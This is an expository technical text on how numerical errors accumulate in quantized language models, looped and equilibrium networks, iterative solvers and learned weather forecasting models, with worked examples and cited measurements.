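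### Rounding four weights

Four bits can represent 16 different values, three bits 8, and two bits 4. A quantization program typically takes a group of neighbouring weights, 128 for example, and lays an evenly spaced grid over their range. It stores the grid's step size once, in higher precision, and for each weight it stores only the index of the nearest grid point.

Suppose a group contains four weights: 0.42, −0.17, 0.11 and −0.05. A grid that is symmetric around zero leaves one label unused, so the largest weight lies 7 steps from zero with four bits, 3 steps with three bits and 1 step with two.

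| Original weight | 4 bits (step 0.06) | 3 bits (step 0.14) | 2 bits (step 0.42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.14 | 0 |
| 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0 |
| −0.05 | −0.06 | 0 | 0 |

With four bits, the error is 4% of the length of the whole weight vector. It is 14% with three bits and 44% with two.

An ordinary rounding error depends on the numbers in each calculation, so it varies from token to token. A quantization error is fixed when the program rounds the weight, and it enters every later calculation that uses that weight, just as the Patriot's software reused its stored value of 0.1.

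The error in a layer's output still varies with the inputs, because each input multiplies the error in its weight. If all four inputs are 1, the exact weighted sum is 0.31 and the 3-bit weights give 0.42, which is 0.11 too high. If the inputs are 1, −1, 1 and −1, the exact sum is 0.75 and the 3-bit weights give 0.70, which is 0.05 too low.

### The recurrence, measured in Qwen3

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, followed these errors through five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They ran each original model and its 3-bit version on the same text and compared the vectors entering each transformer block. Their measure of accumulated error is the *noise-to-signal ratio*:

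R = (length of the difference)² / (length of the original vector)²

with both squared lengths summed over all tokens. Because of the squares, R = 0.01 means a difference of 10%. From one block to the next, the ratio approximately follows

R(next) = G × R + Q

The *gain* G is the factor by which a block multiplies the ratio it receives, and the *source error* Q is the ratio that the block's own rounded weights add. G and Q are squared counterparts of the amplification factor and the local error, so a gain of 1.21 corresponds to an amplification factor of 1.1.

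To separate the two, Zhou and colleagues combined both versions of each block with both versions of its input:

| | Clean input | Input from the quantized model |
|---|---|---|
| Original block | Reference output | Difference from the reference is inherited error, which gives G |
| Quantized block | Difference from the reference is new error, which gives Q | Difference from the reference is the total error |

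The inherited and new errors don't add up exactly to the total, because the new error is measured here on the clean input, which leaves out a small interaction between the two. The derivation in the first section has no such remainder because it uses the local error on the imperfect input. The total also depends on the directions of the two errors. If the inherited ratio is 0.04 and the new one is 0.01, the total is 0.05 when the errors are at right angles, 0.09 when they point the same way, and 0.01 when they point in opposite directions.

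The short recurrence leaves out both effects, but Zhou and colleagues closely reproduced the observed error with it by starting from zero and applying the measured values of G and Q block by block. On a logarithmic scale, R² (the share of variation explained) was 0.98 for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and 0.92 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This confirms that the neglected terms are usually small, but it isn't a forecast, because G comes from the same run as the errors it is used to reconstruct.

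At every depth, most of the error was inherited from earlier blocks. New error made up a noticeable share only in the early blocks. In the middle blocks, the two smallest models repeatedly amplified the inherited error, while the larger ones passed it on almost unchanged or damped it slightly, apart from a few isolated peaks. The larger models also added less new error in most blocks, although a model did not always add less than the next smaller one.

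### How much performance survives

Zhou and colleagues also measured what share of its above-chance score each model retained on nine tests. On a four-choice test, where guessing scores 25%, a model that drops from 75% to 65% retains 80%, because its score is now 40 points above chance instead of 50.

| Bits per weight | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
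| 4 | 70.8% | 80.7% | 95.4% | 95.9% | 98.1% |
| 3 | 30.6% | 44.2% | 72.4% | 81.2% | 87.9% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 3.6% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 8.4% |

The 3-bit results match the measured errors, with models that introduce less error and amplify it less retaining more of their performance. But the amount of error introduced and the amplification both change with model size, and no experiment changed one while holding the other fixed, so it is unclear how much the weaker amplification contributes.

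Another reason for caution is that G comes from the total squared error, which a few very large vector entries can dominate. When Zhou and colleagues used a similar total to predict which of two differently sized models would retain more performance, it was right only 47.7% of the time, no better than chance. The error in a typical entry was right almost 90% of the time. By that measure, too, the larger models had less accumulated and less new error, but the paper doesn't give a gain for it.

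At two bits, larger models lose their advantage. The measured gains don't explain this because they were measured on 3-bit models, and a block may respond quite differently when the error is almost as large as the signal.

Performance also depends on the task. With three bits, the smallest model retained 55.3% of its performance on common-sense questions but only 20.9% on reasoning tests. The two kinds of task multiply the same weight errors by different inputs. In several models, the vectors from GSM8K problems lined up more closely with the weight errors than those from HellaSwag or ordinary text, as the inputs of 1 did in the four-weight example.

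### Compensating within a layer

Because quantization errors are known before anyone uses the model, a program can compensate for them. GPTQ, which Elias Frantar and colleagues published in 2023, rounds the weights in a row one after another. After each rounding, it adjusts the remaining weights to offset the error as well as possible on a sample of text.

The size of the adjustment depends on how the inputs vary together. If the four inputs in the example are always equal, only the sum of the weights matters, and the program can simply pass each error on to the next weight:

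1. 0.42 lies on the 3-bit grid and stays as it is.
2. −0.17 becomes −0.14, which is 0.03 too high, so the next weight's target drops from 0.11 to 0.08.
3. 0.08 becomes 0.14, which is 0.06 too high, so the last target drops from −0.05 to −0.11.
4. −0.11 becomes −0.14.

The weights now add up to 0.28 instead of 0.31, an error of 0.03, compared with 0.11 when each weight was rounded separately. The last weight is further from its original value than before, but its error offsets the others. This works only for inputs like those in the sample. For inputs of 1, −1, 1 and −1, the compensated weights are off by 0.09, while the separately rounded weights are off by 0.05.

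GPTQ greatly benefits real layers on average. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, a 3-bit Qwen3-8B kept 37.9% of its performance with each weight rounded separately and 83.3% with GPTQ.

### Compensating for earlier layers

This kind of compensation makes the rounded layer behave like the original layer on the same input. If the input already contains an error, even a perfect copy of the original layer passes that error on. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 2 and should receive 1.0, but rounding in earlier layers has changed the input to 1.1. The original weight then gives 2.2 instead of 2. *Quantization Error Propagation* (Arai and Ichikawa, 2025) therefore moves the weight towards 2/1.1, or about 1.82, before rounding it. With that weight, the layer outputs 2 despite the error in its input.

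A real layer has to use the same weights for every input, so the program computes the correction that fits best over a sample of text. This correction can remove only the part of the inherited error that a linear function of the layer's inputs can predict. A setting α between 0 and 1 controls how much of the correction the program applies.

Guo (2026), in *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?*, worked out what this can achieve in an idealised network, which has random linear layers and rounding errors that average zero. The expected noise-to-signal ratio follows the same recurrence as in Qwen3, with

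G = (1 − α)² + ν and Q = ν

where ν is the ratio that one layer's rounding adds. With ν = 0.01 and 64 layers, this gives:

| Correction α | Gain G per layer | R after 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.0135 |
| 1 (full) | 0.01 | 0.0101 |

With full correction, almost the only error left is that of the last layer, and half of the correction already achieves nearly as much.

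In real models the correction is less complete. Arai and Ichikawa report that adding it to 3-bit GPTQ lowered the perplexity of Llama-2-7B from 10.88 to 7.90 at half strength, but only to 8.17 at full strength. For Llama-2-70B, perplexity fell from 4.86 to 4.77 at full strength, and to 4.10 when the correction was applied at half strength in most layers and omitted from some. They attribute the weaker results at full strength to overfitting, in which the correction fits the sample text too closely. The correction improved 53 of 60 combinations of model, method and precision. The other seven were all 2-bit models that were unusable with or without it, with perplexity above 1,000 in both cases.

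Arai and Ichikawa also stated as a theorem that the correction never makes the final error larger. Guo disproved it with two layers that each multiply by 1. Suppose rounding adds 0.1 to the first weight and subtracts 0.1 from the second. Without the correction, the output is 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, because the two errors nearly cancel. The correction lowers the second weight's target to 0.91, rounding still subtracts 0.1, and the output falls to 0.89. If rounding had added 0.1 to both weights, the correction would have reduced the error from 0.21 to 0.11.

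Such cancellation seems to be rare in practice. In two small language models, Guo measured how much the inherited and new errors overlap in each weight matrix. The overlap was always less than a tenth of the level at which a half-strength correction would do harm.

The corrections worked less well on new text. In Pythia-160M, corrections fitted to one sample increased the error on other text in up to 12 of 48 weight matrices. Guo also tested two models with 8 billion parameters at four bits, each on two texts with three samples. A half-strength correction lowered perplexity in all 12 cases, but only slightly. Llama-3-8B's average perplexity on Wikipedia text, for example, fell from 8.26 to 8.03.

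### Do later layers repair errors?

Radiation and ageing circuits occasionally flip a single bit in a computer. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, imitated this in three language models by flipping one bit in one number during a run and checking the answer. In one experiment they varied the block in which the fault occurred. Phi-3.5-mini, which has 32 blocks, scored as follows on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions:

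| Location of the fault | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No fault | 85.20% |
| One of the first 29 blocks | 81.26–82.21% |
| One of the last three blocks | 80.16–80.39% |

The other two models were also most vulnerable in their last three or four blocks. Huang and colleagues conclude that transformer layers naturally correct errors, mainly through activation functions and residual connections, and that too few layers remain after a late fault to correct it.

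The difference is smaller than this explanation suggests. A fault in an early or middle block caused a drop of 3.0 to 3.9 percentage points, and one in the last three blocks caused a drop of 4.8 to 5.0. Most of the damage therefore remained even when dozens of blocks followed the faulty one.

The gains measured in Qwen3 are also evidence against general self-correction, since even the larger models damped inherited errors only slightly, if at all. Arai and Ichikawa quantized only the first ten blocks of a model and found that the error kept growing in the later, unquantized blocks. A residual connection passes the old error on in full, so it does not remove the error by itself.

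Unlike quantization, however, a flipped bit changes only one number at one token. In the experiment with different blocks, the fault occurred while the model was processing the last token of the prompt, so the stored keys and values of the earlier tokens were intact. Later blocks could therefore draw correct information from those tokens and add it to the residual stream. This would make the vector longer, so the error would be a smaller part of it even though the error itself had not shrunk. That would explain why early faults do somewhat less harm, but it would not help a quantized model, in which every token carries errors.

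An unchanged answer also doesn't show that an error has shrunk, because any error too small to close the logit margin leaves the answer the same. Many bit flips cause only small errors to begin with. In fp16, flipping any of the ten fraction bits changes a normal number by at most half its value. Flipping the highest exponent bit can turn 0.5 into 32,768, and later layers did not correct the errors from this flip. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it reduced Phi's accuracy to 62.79%, while flips in other positions left accuracy between 80.46% and 92.89%. Huang and colleagues give Phi's accuracy without faults as 84.00%, well below 92.89%, so either these runs used different questions or the results are noisy. If the results are noisy, the gap of a point or two between early and late blocks is also less certain.

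Another experiment flipped bits in the stored keys and values. Accuracy on ARC was 82.50% for faults in layer 8 and 73.33% for faults in layer 9. Almost the same number of blocks follow each layer, so repair by later blocks can't explain the difference. If the difference isn't noise, the content of a layer's keys and values matters more than its depth. A direct test of self-correction would measure the gain G for single flipped bits, block by block, instead of counting changed answers.

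## Iterations that correct their own errors: Newton's method and looped networks

The later layers of the quantized models removed little of the error passed on from earlier layers. Some numerical methods remove most of their error at every step, because each step compares the current answer with the original problem. Looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly, resemble these methods, and many of them reach a state that stops changing, but the answer can still be wrong at that point.

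### Newton's method

To find the square root of 2, Newton's method replaces a guess y with the average of y and 2/y. If y is too large, 2/y is too small, so the root lies between them. Starting from 1, the guesses are 1.5, 1.41667, 1.414216 and then a value correct to about 12 digits.

If the current error is e = y − √2, the next error is

(y + 2/y)/2 − √2 = (y − √2)²/(2y) = e²/(2y)

One step therefore reduces an error of 0.01 to about 0.000035, and the next step reduces it to 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. The amplification factor is e/(2y), which is 0.0035 for an error of 0.01 and decreases as the error shrinks.

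Early rounding errors have no lasting effect on such a method. Even if a hardware fault changed the guess to 1.5 halfway through, four more steps would restore full fp64 accuracy. This works because the formula uses the number 2 at every step, and an error in the guess doesn't change that number. An error in the 2 itself is permanent. If the program had stored 2.01, every positive guess would converge to 1.4177.

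### Contraction and the error that remains

A *fixed point* of a function F is a value that F leaves unchanged. If the Lipschitz constant of F is some α below 1, F is a *contraction*. It has exactly one fixed point, and each application of F multiplies the distance to that point by at most α. Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) give a simple example in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*. Repeatedly replacing x with (x + 1)/2 leads to 1 from any start, because each step halves the distance to 1. Repeatedly replacing x with x + 1 instead preserves the difference between any two starting values.

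If each step also adds a local error β, the bound on the accumulated error levels off at β/(1 − α), as in the first section. When α = 0.99, this limit is 100β, and more steps don't lower it.

Programs often stop when a step changes the result very little, but the result may still be some distance from the fixed point. If the contraction factor is α, the distance remaining after a step of length s can be as large as αs/(1 − α). With α = 0.9, a result that has just changed by 2% could still be 18% away.

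### Iterative refinement

Gaussian elimination makes no use of the original equations once it has an answer. Iterative refinement goes back to them:

1. Solve Ax = b by elimination in low precision, which gives an approximate solution x̂.
2. Compute the *residual* r = b − Ax̂ in high precision. (It has nothing to do with residual connections.)
3. Solve Ad = r in low precision, reusing the work from step 1.
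4. Add the correction d to x̂ and return to step 2.

Take the single equation 3x = 1 and a crude solver that multiplies by 0.33 instead of dividing by 3:

| Current x | Residual 1 − 3x | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.0033 |
| 0.3333 | 0.0001 | 0.000033 |
| 0.333333 | 0.000001 | 0.00000033 |

The solver is off by 1% in every round, but that is 1% of an ever smaller residual, so each round adds two correct digits.

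The residual needs high precision because it is the difference of two nearly equal numbers. If the program rounded 3 × 0.3333 to two digits, it would get 1.0 and a residual of zero, so x would stay at 0.3333. The residual also determines which problem the method solves, as *Interprecision transfers in iterative refinement* (2024) explains. With 3.01 in place of 3 in the residual, x would converge to 0.3322. An error in the solver, by contrast, only slows the method down, as long as it still converges.

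James Wilkinson and colleagues were already refining solutions this way in 1948, according to *Balancing Inexactness in Mixed Precision Matrix Computations* (2026). The method is attractive today because it is fast. For N equations, elimination takes a number of operations proportional to N³, but each round of refinement takes only a multiple of N², which is less than 1% as many for 1,000 equations. Elimination can therefore run in fast 16-bit arithmetic.

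Each round multiplies the error by roughly the condition number times the unit roundoff of the low-precision solve, so this product must be below 1 for the error to shrink. With fp16, the condition number can be at most about 2,000. A variant replaces step 3 with GMRES, an iterative solver that uses the low-precision factors only to speed up convergence. Under the conditions in *Mixed Precision GMRES-based Iterative Refinement with Recycling* (2022), fp16 elimination and fp64 for everything else allow condition numbers up to about 34 million. Extra precision inside GMRES raises this limit to about 190 billion.

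Refinement has a floor too. *Using MultiPrecisonArrays.jl* (2023) gives the remaining relative error as roughly

4(N + 1) × condition number × u(residual) + u(solution)

where the two u's are the unit roundoffs of the formats for the residual and the solution. For 1,000 equations with a condition number of 10,000, an fp64 residual contributes 4 × 10⁻⁹, less than the error from storing the solution in fp32. An fp32 residual would contribute 2.4, so the formula would not guarantee a single correct digit.

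### Networks defined by a fixed point

In 2019 Shaojie Bai, Zico Kolter and Vladlen Koltun proposed replacing a stack of layers with the fixed point of one layer. A network in *Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019) looks for a state z that satisfies

z = f(x, z)

where x is the input and f the trained layer. It can repeat the layer until z stops changing or use a faster root-finding method. Training then needs to store only the final state, not every intermediate one, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of iterations. The layer has to be stable enough for the search to succeed, which nothing in the equation guarantees. McCallum, Arora and Foster (2025), in *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models*, add that the usual gradients are only approximate and often make training unstable. Their version computes exact gradients with far fewer evaluations of the layer.

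People who work on these models also call f(x, z) − z a residual, but it measures only whether the state is still changing. It is zero at every fixed point of the trained layer, including those that give a wrong answer.

Anil and colleagues studied when such networks benefit from extra iterations. They call a network *path independent* if, for a given input, it reaches the same final state from any starting state. To measure this, they run the network on two inputs, then run it again with each input starting from the other's final state. A score of 1 means that each input leads back to its own original result.

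They trained networks on mazes of 9 × 9 squares and tested them on larger ones. On 13 × 13 mazes, a network with a score of 0.32 had an accuracy of 87%, which fell to 0% when an optimiser searched for the most harmful starting state. A network with a score of 1.00 stayed at 100%. Starting from random states during training made networks more path independent and more accurate on harder problems, and penalising path independence made them worse, so the link is probably causal. The state doesn't have to come to rest, though, since one network ended in a repeating cycle and still reached 99.98% accuracy.

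A path-independent network must read its input at every step. Its final output doesn't depend on its starting state, so if the input entered only through that state, all inputs would give the same output. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2022) described maze solvers that got worse when they ran for too long, which they called "overthinking". Keeping a copy of the maze in memory prevented this, and a network trained on 9 × 9 mazes then solved a 201 × 201 maze.

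### A language model with a loop

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) applied these ideas to Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers turn the text into vectors, then a block of four layers runs repeatedly, and two more layers produce the token scores. With 32 passes through the block, the model is effectively 132 layers deep. The block updates a state that starts as random numbers, and each pass takes both the state and the text vectors as input. During training, the number of passes varied at random and averaged 32.

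The first two training runs failed. In one, all tokens ended up with the same vector. In the other, the block's output stopped depending on the incoming state, so 32 passes predicted text no better than one. Such a block is a contraction with a factor of 0, but looping it does nothing useful. Changing the normalisation and lowering the learning rate tenfold made the third run succeed.

On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, Huginn scored 34.9% after one pass, 57.2% after four, 66.1% after eight and 69.9% after 32. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its score rose from 0% after one pass to 42% after 32. A version with averaged weights reached 47% with 64 passes, twice the average number used in training.

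Geiping and colleagues also ran the loop for 128 passes and measured how far each earlier state was from the final state. Many tokens settled on a fixed point, but others orbited or drifted slowly in one direction. Different random starts led to the same patterns. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) counts a token as converged once each pass changes its vector by less than 2%. Some tokens converge in fewer passes than tokens that come before them in the text, and a token's position is a poor predictor of how many passes it needs.

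### Running the loop for longer than in training

Ouro, a family of looped models released in 2025, reads the prompt only once, as its starting state. Training used exactly four passes. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, tested the version with 1.4 billion parameters on GSM8K and then fine-tuned it in two ways:

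| Passes | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning for stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.9% | 76.0% | 75.9% |
| 4 | 75.2% | 80.1% | 82.0% |
| 8 | 58.2% | 60.1% | 74.5% |

The stability method varies the number of passes during training and penalizes passes that strongly amplify small changes to the state. This considerably reduces the damage from extra passes, but accuracy still fell by 7.5 points at eight passes, even though training included runs of up to 16.

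Yang and colleagues had first trained tiny models to add four-digit numbers. Depending on where the normalisation was placed, the state either kept growing or stayed bounded but settled at values that gave wrong sums. With the stability method, accuracy on this task stayed at 100% for any number of passes.

Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, build stability into the architecture. They write one pass as

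new state = A × state + B × input + R(state, input)

where R contains the attention and feed-forward layers. In earlier designs A was either 1 or unrestricted, and the training runs that diverged were those in which its largest eigenvalue reached 1 or more. Parcae restricts A to a list of factors between 0 and 1, one for each entry of the state. This limits only the first term, since R can still amplify errors.

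Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, isolated the effect of A by replacing it with a single number in small Parcae models. They trained the models with at most 16 passes and then ran them for up to 128. Prediction quality stayed constant with A = 0.25, but with A = 1 the state kept growing and predictions got worse outside the range used in training.

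A stable loop doesn't improve forever either. In Parcae, the gains from extra passes shrink exponentially as the loss approaches a limit, as one would expect if each pass removes a fixed share of the distance to a fixed point. The loss that remains at the limit is the loss at the fixed point itself. It is also unclear whether loops are worth the extra compute. *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes that other recent studies mostly find that looped models perform worse than ordinary ones that use the same amount of compute.

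### Recovery from noise

Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, added random noise to the starting state of eight looped models. They also checked whether the state settled, meaning that the last steps were less than a quarter as long as the first. Six of the models show the pattern:

| Model | Reads the prompt | Tokens that settle | Answers after heavy noise |
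|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | Once | 10–19% | Collapse at 4 times the state's size |
| Ouro-2.6B | Once | 93–96% | Collapse at 4 times |
| LoopUS-1.7B | Once | 100% | Collapse at 4 times |
| Parcae-1.3B | Every pass | 100% | No more broken than usual at 50 times |
| Rec-OLMo | Every pass | 100% | No more broken than usual at 50 times |
| Huginn | Every pass | 98–99% | No more broken than usual at 50 times |

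LoopUS shows that a looped network can converge without recovering from an error. Its state always converges, but the point it reaches depends on where it started. After heavy noise, the models that read the prompt only once often wrote fluent text on an unrelated topic, because the noise had destroyed their only copy of the prompt.

The comparison is somewhat unfair for the same reason. In the other three models, the noise replaced one random start with another and left the prompt intact. The result is still informative about errors midway through the loop, because these models use the same block at every pass. After a disturbance, they continue much as if they had started from the disturbed state, so they should recover if enough passes remain. But recovery wasn't exact. With noise 50 times the size of the state, the overlap with the original answers was between 0.39 and 0.77 on a scale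 from 0 to 1. Small remaining differences may have changed an occasional token, after which the texts diverged.

A model without a loop can also partly recover from an error. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added a vector to the residual stream partway through such a model. Over the following layers, the stream's direction moved back towards that of an undisturbed run, and the error along the added vector shrank exponentially. Part of the return may come only from the stream getting longer, as with the flipped bits in the previous section.

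### Settling on a wrong answer

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, looked for wrong fixed points in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a recurrent network that solves 55.0% of a collection of extremely hard Sudokus. On some of the puzzles it failed, the state settled at an incorrect grid. On other puzzles, the state stayed near a wrong grid for many steps before jumping to the solution. In one example they mapped, the state moved to the closer of two fixed points, one correct and one incorrect.

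Ren and Liu also counted repeated digits in the rows, columns and boxes. The count rose slightly around the wrong fixed point, then fell to zero at the solution. A process that only reduced this count would get stuck around the wrong fixed point, although they don't claim that the network works this way.

The network failed in the opposite way on easy puzzles. With only one row missing, it sometimes found the solution and then moved away from it. It kept its answer on only about 75% of these puzzles because it had been trained only on hard ones. Adding easier puzzles to the training data fixed this and raised accuracy on the hard collection to 59.9%.

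A completed Sudoku is as easy to check as an equation, since it must match the given digits and repeat no digit in any row, column or box. The network learned from correct solutions during training, but when it runs, nothing in the loop checks the grid or measures how far it is from a valid one. Path independence would not help, because a network could reach the same wrong grid from every start, just as Newton's method with 2.01 in place of 2 always reaches 1.4177.

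Ren and Liu improved the results by running the network several times on each puzzle. They varied the runs by relabelling the digits, for example swapping all the 3s and 7s, and by using ten versions of the network saved at different points in training. Adding noise directly to the state did not help consistently, because it usually scrambled the information there. A majority vote among the runs that finished, combined with the easier training puzzles, raised accuracy to 96.9%. Voting works here because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. A program that checked each grid against the rules could accept a correct one even if only one run had found it. Many questions that people ask a language model have no such simple test, so the generated answers are harder to check externally.

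## Learned weather models run on their own forecasts

A weather model calculates how the atmosphere will look a short time ahead, then repeats the calculation from the result. Traditional models calculate each step from the equations of physics. Since 2023, neural networks that learn this step from data instead have matched or beaten traditional models on many measures.

Most of these networks learn from about 40 years of ERA5, a *reanalysis*, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physics-based model. The network receives the global weather at one time and learns to predict the weather a short time later, typically six hours. A ten-day forecast is a rollout of forty such steps, each after the first starting from the previous output. Like the looped models that receive their prompt only once, a learned weather model receives observations only at the start.

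### Errors from the start and errors from the steps

Nobody knows the current state of the atmosphere exactly, so a forecast starts with some error, which the atmosphere's dynamics would amplify even if every step of the model were perfect. The learned model also adds a local error at each step.

Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, measure the squared difference in wind between forecasts that start slightly apart. For errors of the usual size, it doubles in about a day. The difference itself then grows by a factor of about 1.09 per six-hour step, and the recurrence gives

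E₄₀ ≤ 32 E₀ + 342 β

where E₀ is the initial error and β the local error. (The growth stops once the forecast has no more in common with the real weather than a random map for the season.) A local error one tenth as large as the initial error could therefore do about as much damage over ten days. If the local errors have unrelated directions, the factor of 342 falls to about 74.

For a learned step, there is a second way to split the error. The first section compared the perfect step F and the imperfect step G on the same imperfect input. One can also compare them on the true input:

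yₙ − xₙ = [G(yₙ₋₁) − G(xₙ₋₁)] + [G(xₙ₋₁) − F(xₙ₋₁)]

The second bracket is the error that one-step training measures, because the training inputs are real weather states. The first bracket depends on how strongly the network amplifies differences, which may not match how strongly the atmosphere amplifies them. In the original split, the atmosphere determines the amplification, but the local error is the network's error on its own flawed forecasts, which one-step training never measures. A low one-step error on real weather therefore does not guarantee a good rollout.

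### Shorter steps can make the forecast worse

Euler's method is consistent because its local error shrinks with the square of the step size. The error of a learned step follows no such rate. It depends on the data, the network and the training, and part of it may remain however short the step is. Going from 24-hour to one-hour steps raises the number of steps in a ten-day forecast from 10 to 240, so the local error has to fall at least 24-fold to keep the sum of the local errors from growing.

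Pangu-Weather, a 2023 model, consists of four separate networks with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Its developers intended the shorter steps only to fill gaps, so a 31-hour forecast takes one 24-hour step, one 6-hour step and one 1-hour step. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) ran each network on its own. They counted a forecast as skilful while its predicted deviations from normal correlated with the real ones at 0.6 or higher. Pangu stayed skilful for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps but for only 2.0 days with 1-hour steps.

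The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) uses long steps for the same reason. In December 2026 it announced experimental six-week forecasts with a learned model that advances 24 hours at a time, so each forecast takes 42 steps instead of the 168 needed with six-hour steps. According to *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026), the longer step limits how much error accumulates, and the model matches the skill of ECMWF's physics-based forecasts from week two to week six. The model also differs from ECMWF's shorter-range learned model in its coarser grid and additional variables.

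### Inputs unlike the training data

After the first step, a network's input contains its own errors, and it may never have seen such inputs in training. This is called *distribution shift*. (The next section covers the bounds on it from research on imitation learning.)

Distribution shift can occur even without a rollout. Learned models at ECMWF start from the same estimate of current weather as the physics-based model. When ECMWF prepared a major update to how it produces this estimate, the existing learned model's errors in near-surface temperature rose by up to 20%. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that further training, including a few months of the new data, removed the problem except for a small effect in the Arctic.

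The *pushforward trick*, from *Message Passing Neural PDE Solvers* (2022), exposes a network to its own errors during training:

1. Start from a true state and let the network predict the next one.
2. Treat this flawed prediction as a fixed input and let the network take another step.
3. Compare the result with the true state at that time, and adjust the weights for the second step only.

The network thus learns to produce the right output from a slightly wrong input, much as the correction for inherited quantization errors does. It can learn to remove errors only if they follow a pattern. If two different true states could have led to the same flawed input, the network can't learn to tell which one it was.

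Adding random noise to the inputs is simpler, but random noise doesn't resemble a network's real errors. The pushforward trick can also fail if training uses it too early, probably because an untrained network's predictions are too poor to be useful inputs. In *BubbleML* (2023), a study of simulated boiling liquids, training failed when every iteration used the trick. Training worked when the probability of using the trick rose gradually, reaching 50% halfway through.

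*Message Passing Neural PDE Solvers* also describes how to reduce the number of times errors re-enter the network. Each call predicts several time steps at once, so the program needs correspondingly fewer calls.

### Small scales

Training usually minimises a squared or absolute error, which gives little weight to small-scale features. If eddies have 1% of the amplitude of the large weather systems, they contribute 0.01% of the squared signal, so leaving them out barely increases the squared error. Networks also tend to learn large-scale patterns first, which is known as *spectral bias*.

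Chattopadhyay, Sun and Hassanzadeh (2023), in *Challenges of learning multi-scale dynamics with AI weather models*, traced the instability of long rollouts to this neglect of small scales. Small-scale errors hardly affect a single step, but they grow and spread as each output becomes the next input, until the forecast becomes unphysical. *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning* (2026) gives the same explanation for learned simulations of turbulence. Chattopadhyay and colleagues propose adding a term to the loss that penalises small-scale errors, and combining the network with a Runge–Kutta solver.

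PDE-Refiner, which Lippe and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects small features within each time step. The network first makes an ordinary prediction, and the program adds random noise to it. The network then estimates the noise from the noisy prediction and the previous state, and the program subtracts the estimate. Noise of a given size hides all weaker features, so the network can't copy them from its first prediction and must compute them again from the previous state. The program repeats this with less noise, which reveals still weaker features. A survey, *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023), reports much more stable rollouts in several fluid simulations with only three refinements, which means running the network four times per time step instead of once.

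### Training on several steps, and blurring

Developers can also run the network for several steps during training and penalise the error at each one. Google DeepMind trained its 2022 model GraphCast on rollouts of up to three days, or twelve steps. Training this way makes later steps more accurate on average but also encourages blurred forecasts.

Suppose a storm of strength 1 is equally likely to be at either of two places, and a model forecasts the storm strength at each. A forecast that puts the whole storm at one place has a squared error of 0 if it is right and 2 if it is wrong, for an average of 1. A blurred forecast, with half a storm at each place, always has a squared error of 0.5, so it scores better even though it describes weather that cannot occur. When a model is trained to forecast further ahead, the storm's position is more uncertain, and blurring reduces the average error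 more. The supplement to *GraphCast* (2022) examines the link between the length of the training rollouts and blurring.

Selz and Craig measured the blurring in several learned models by comparing the energy of each model's winds at different scales with that of ECMWF's physics-based model. Most of the learned models had grid points about 28 kilometres apart, but their winds lacked energy at scales below 500 to 1,000 kilometres and were about as smooth as those of a physics-based model with an 80-kilometre grid. FourCastNet was the smoothest even though it was trained on no more than two consecutive steps, so the blurring is not caused only by long training rollouts.

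### Ensembles

A model can avoid blurring its forecasts by producing many possible ones. GenCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, starts each 12-hour step from random noise and turns it into one plausible weather state. Repeating the whole forecast with different noise gives an *ensemble*. In Selz and Craig's comparison, GenCast kept realistic wind energy down to scales of about 300 kilometres.

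ECMWF's learned ensemble uses random noise too, but its training compares two forecasts with the actual outcome. In its simplest form, the score for two forecasts a and b and an outcome y is

(|a − y| + |b − y|)/2 − |a − b|/2

and lower is better. If the storm in the example has an even chance of hitting a town, two half-strength forecasts score 0.5. Two forecasts that each independently predict a full storm or none, with equal probability, score 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 on average. The second term rewards them for differing, so the blurred forecast no longer wins.

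### How current models score

ECMWF has run its learned model AIFS operationally since February 2025 and the ensemble version since July 2025. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS forecasts several days ahead typically have errors 5–15% smaller than the physics-based model's. For rain and snow the gain is about 10%, equivalent to half a day to a day of extra lead time. AIFS also predicts the position of tropical cyclones much better, but it makes them too weak, as expected from a smooth forecast.

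Version 2 of both AIFS models replaced version 1 in May 2026, and on the same day ECMWF stopped running Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, FourCastNet and the early model Aurora. Clare and colleagues report wave-height errors about 10% smaller than those of the physics-based model. The single-forecast model's forecasts are also less smooth than before and have more realistic vertical winds, but these improvements did not directly raise its scores.

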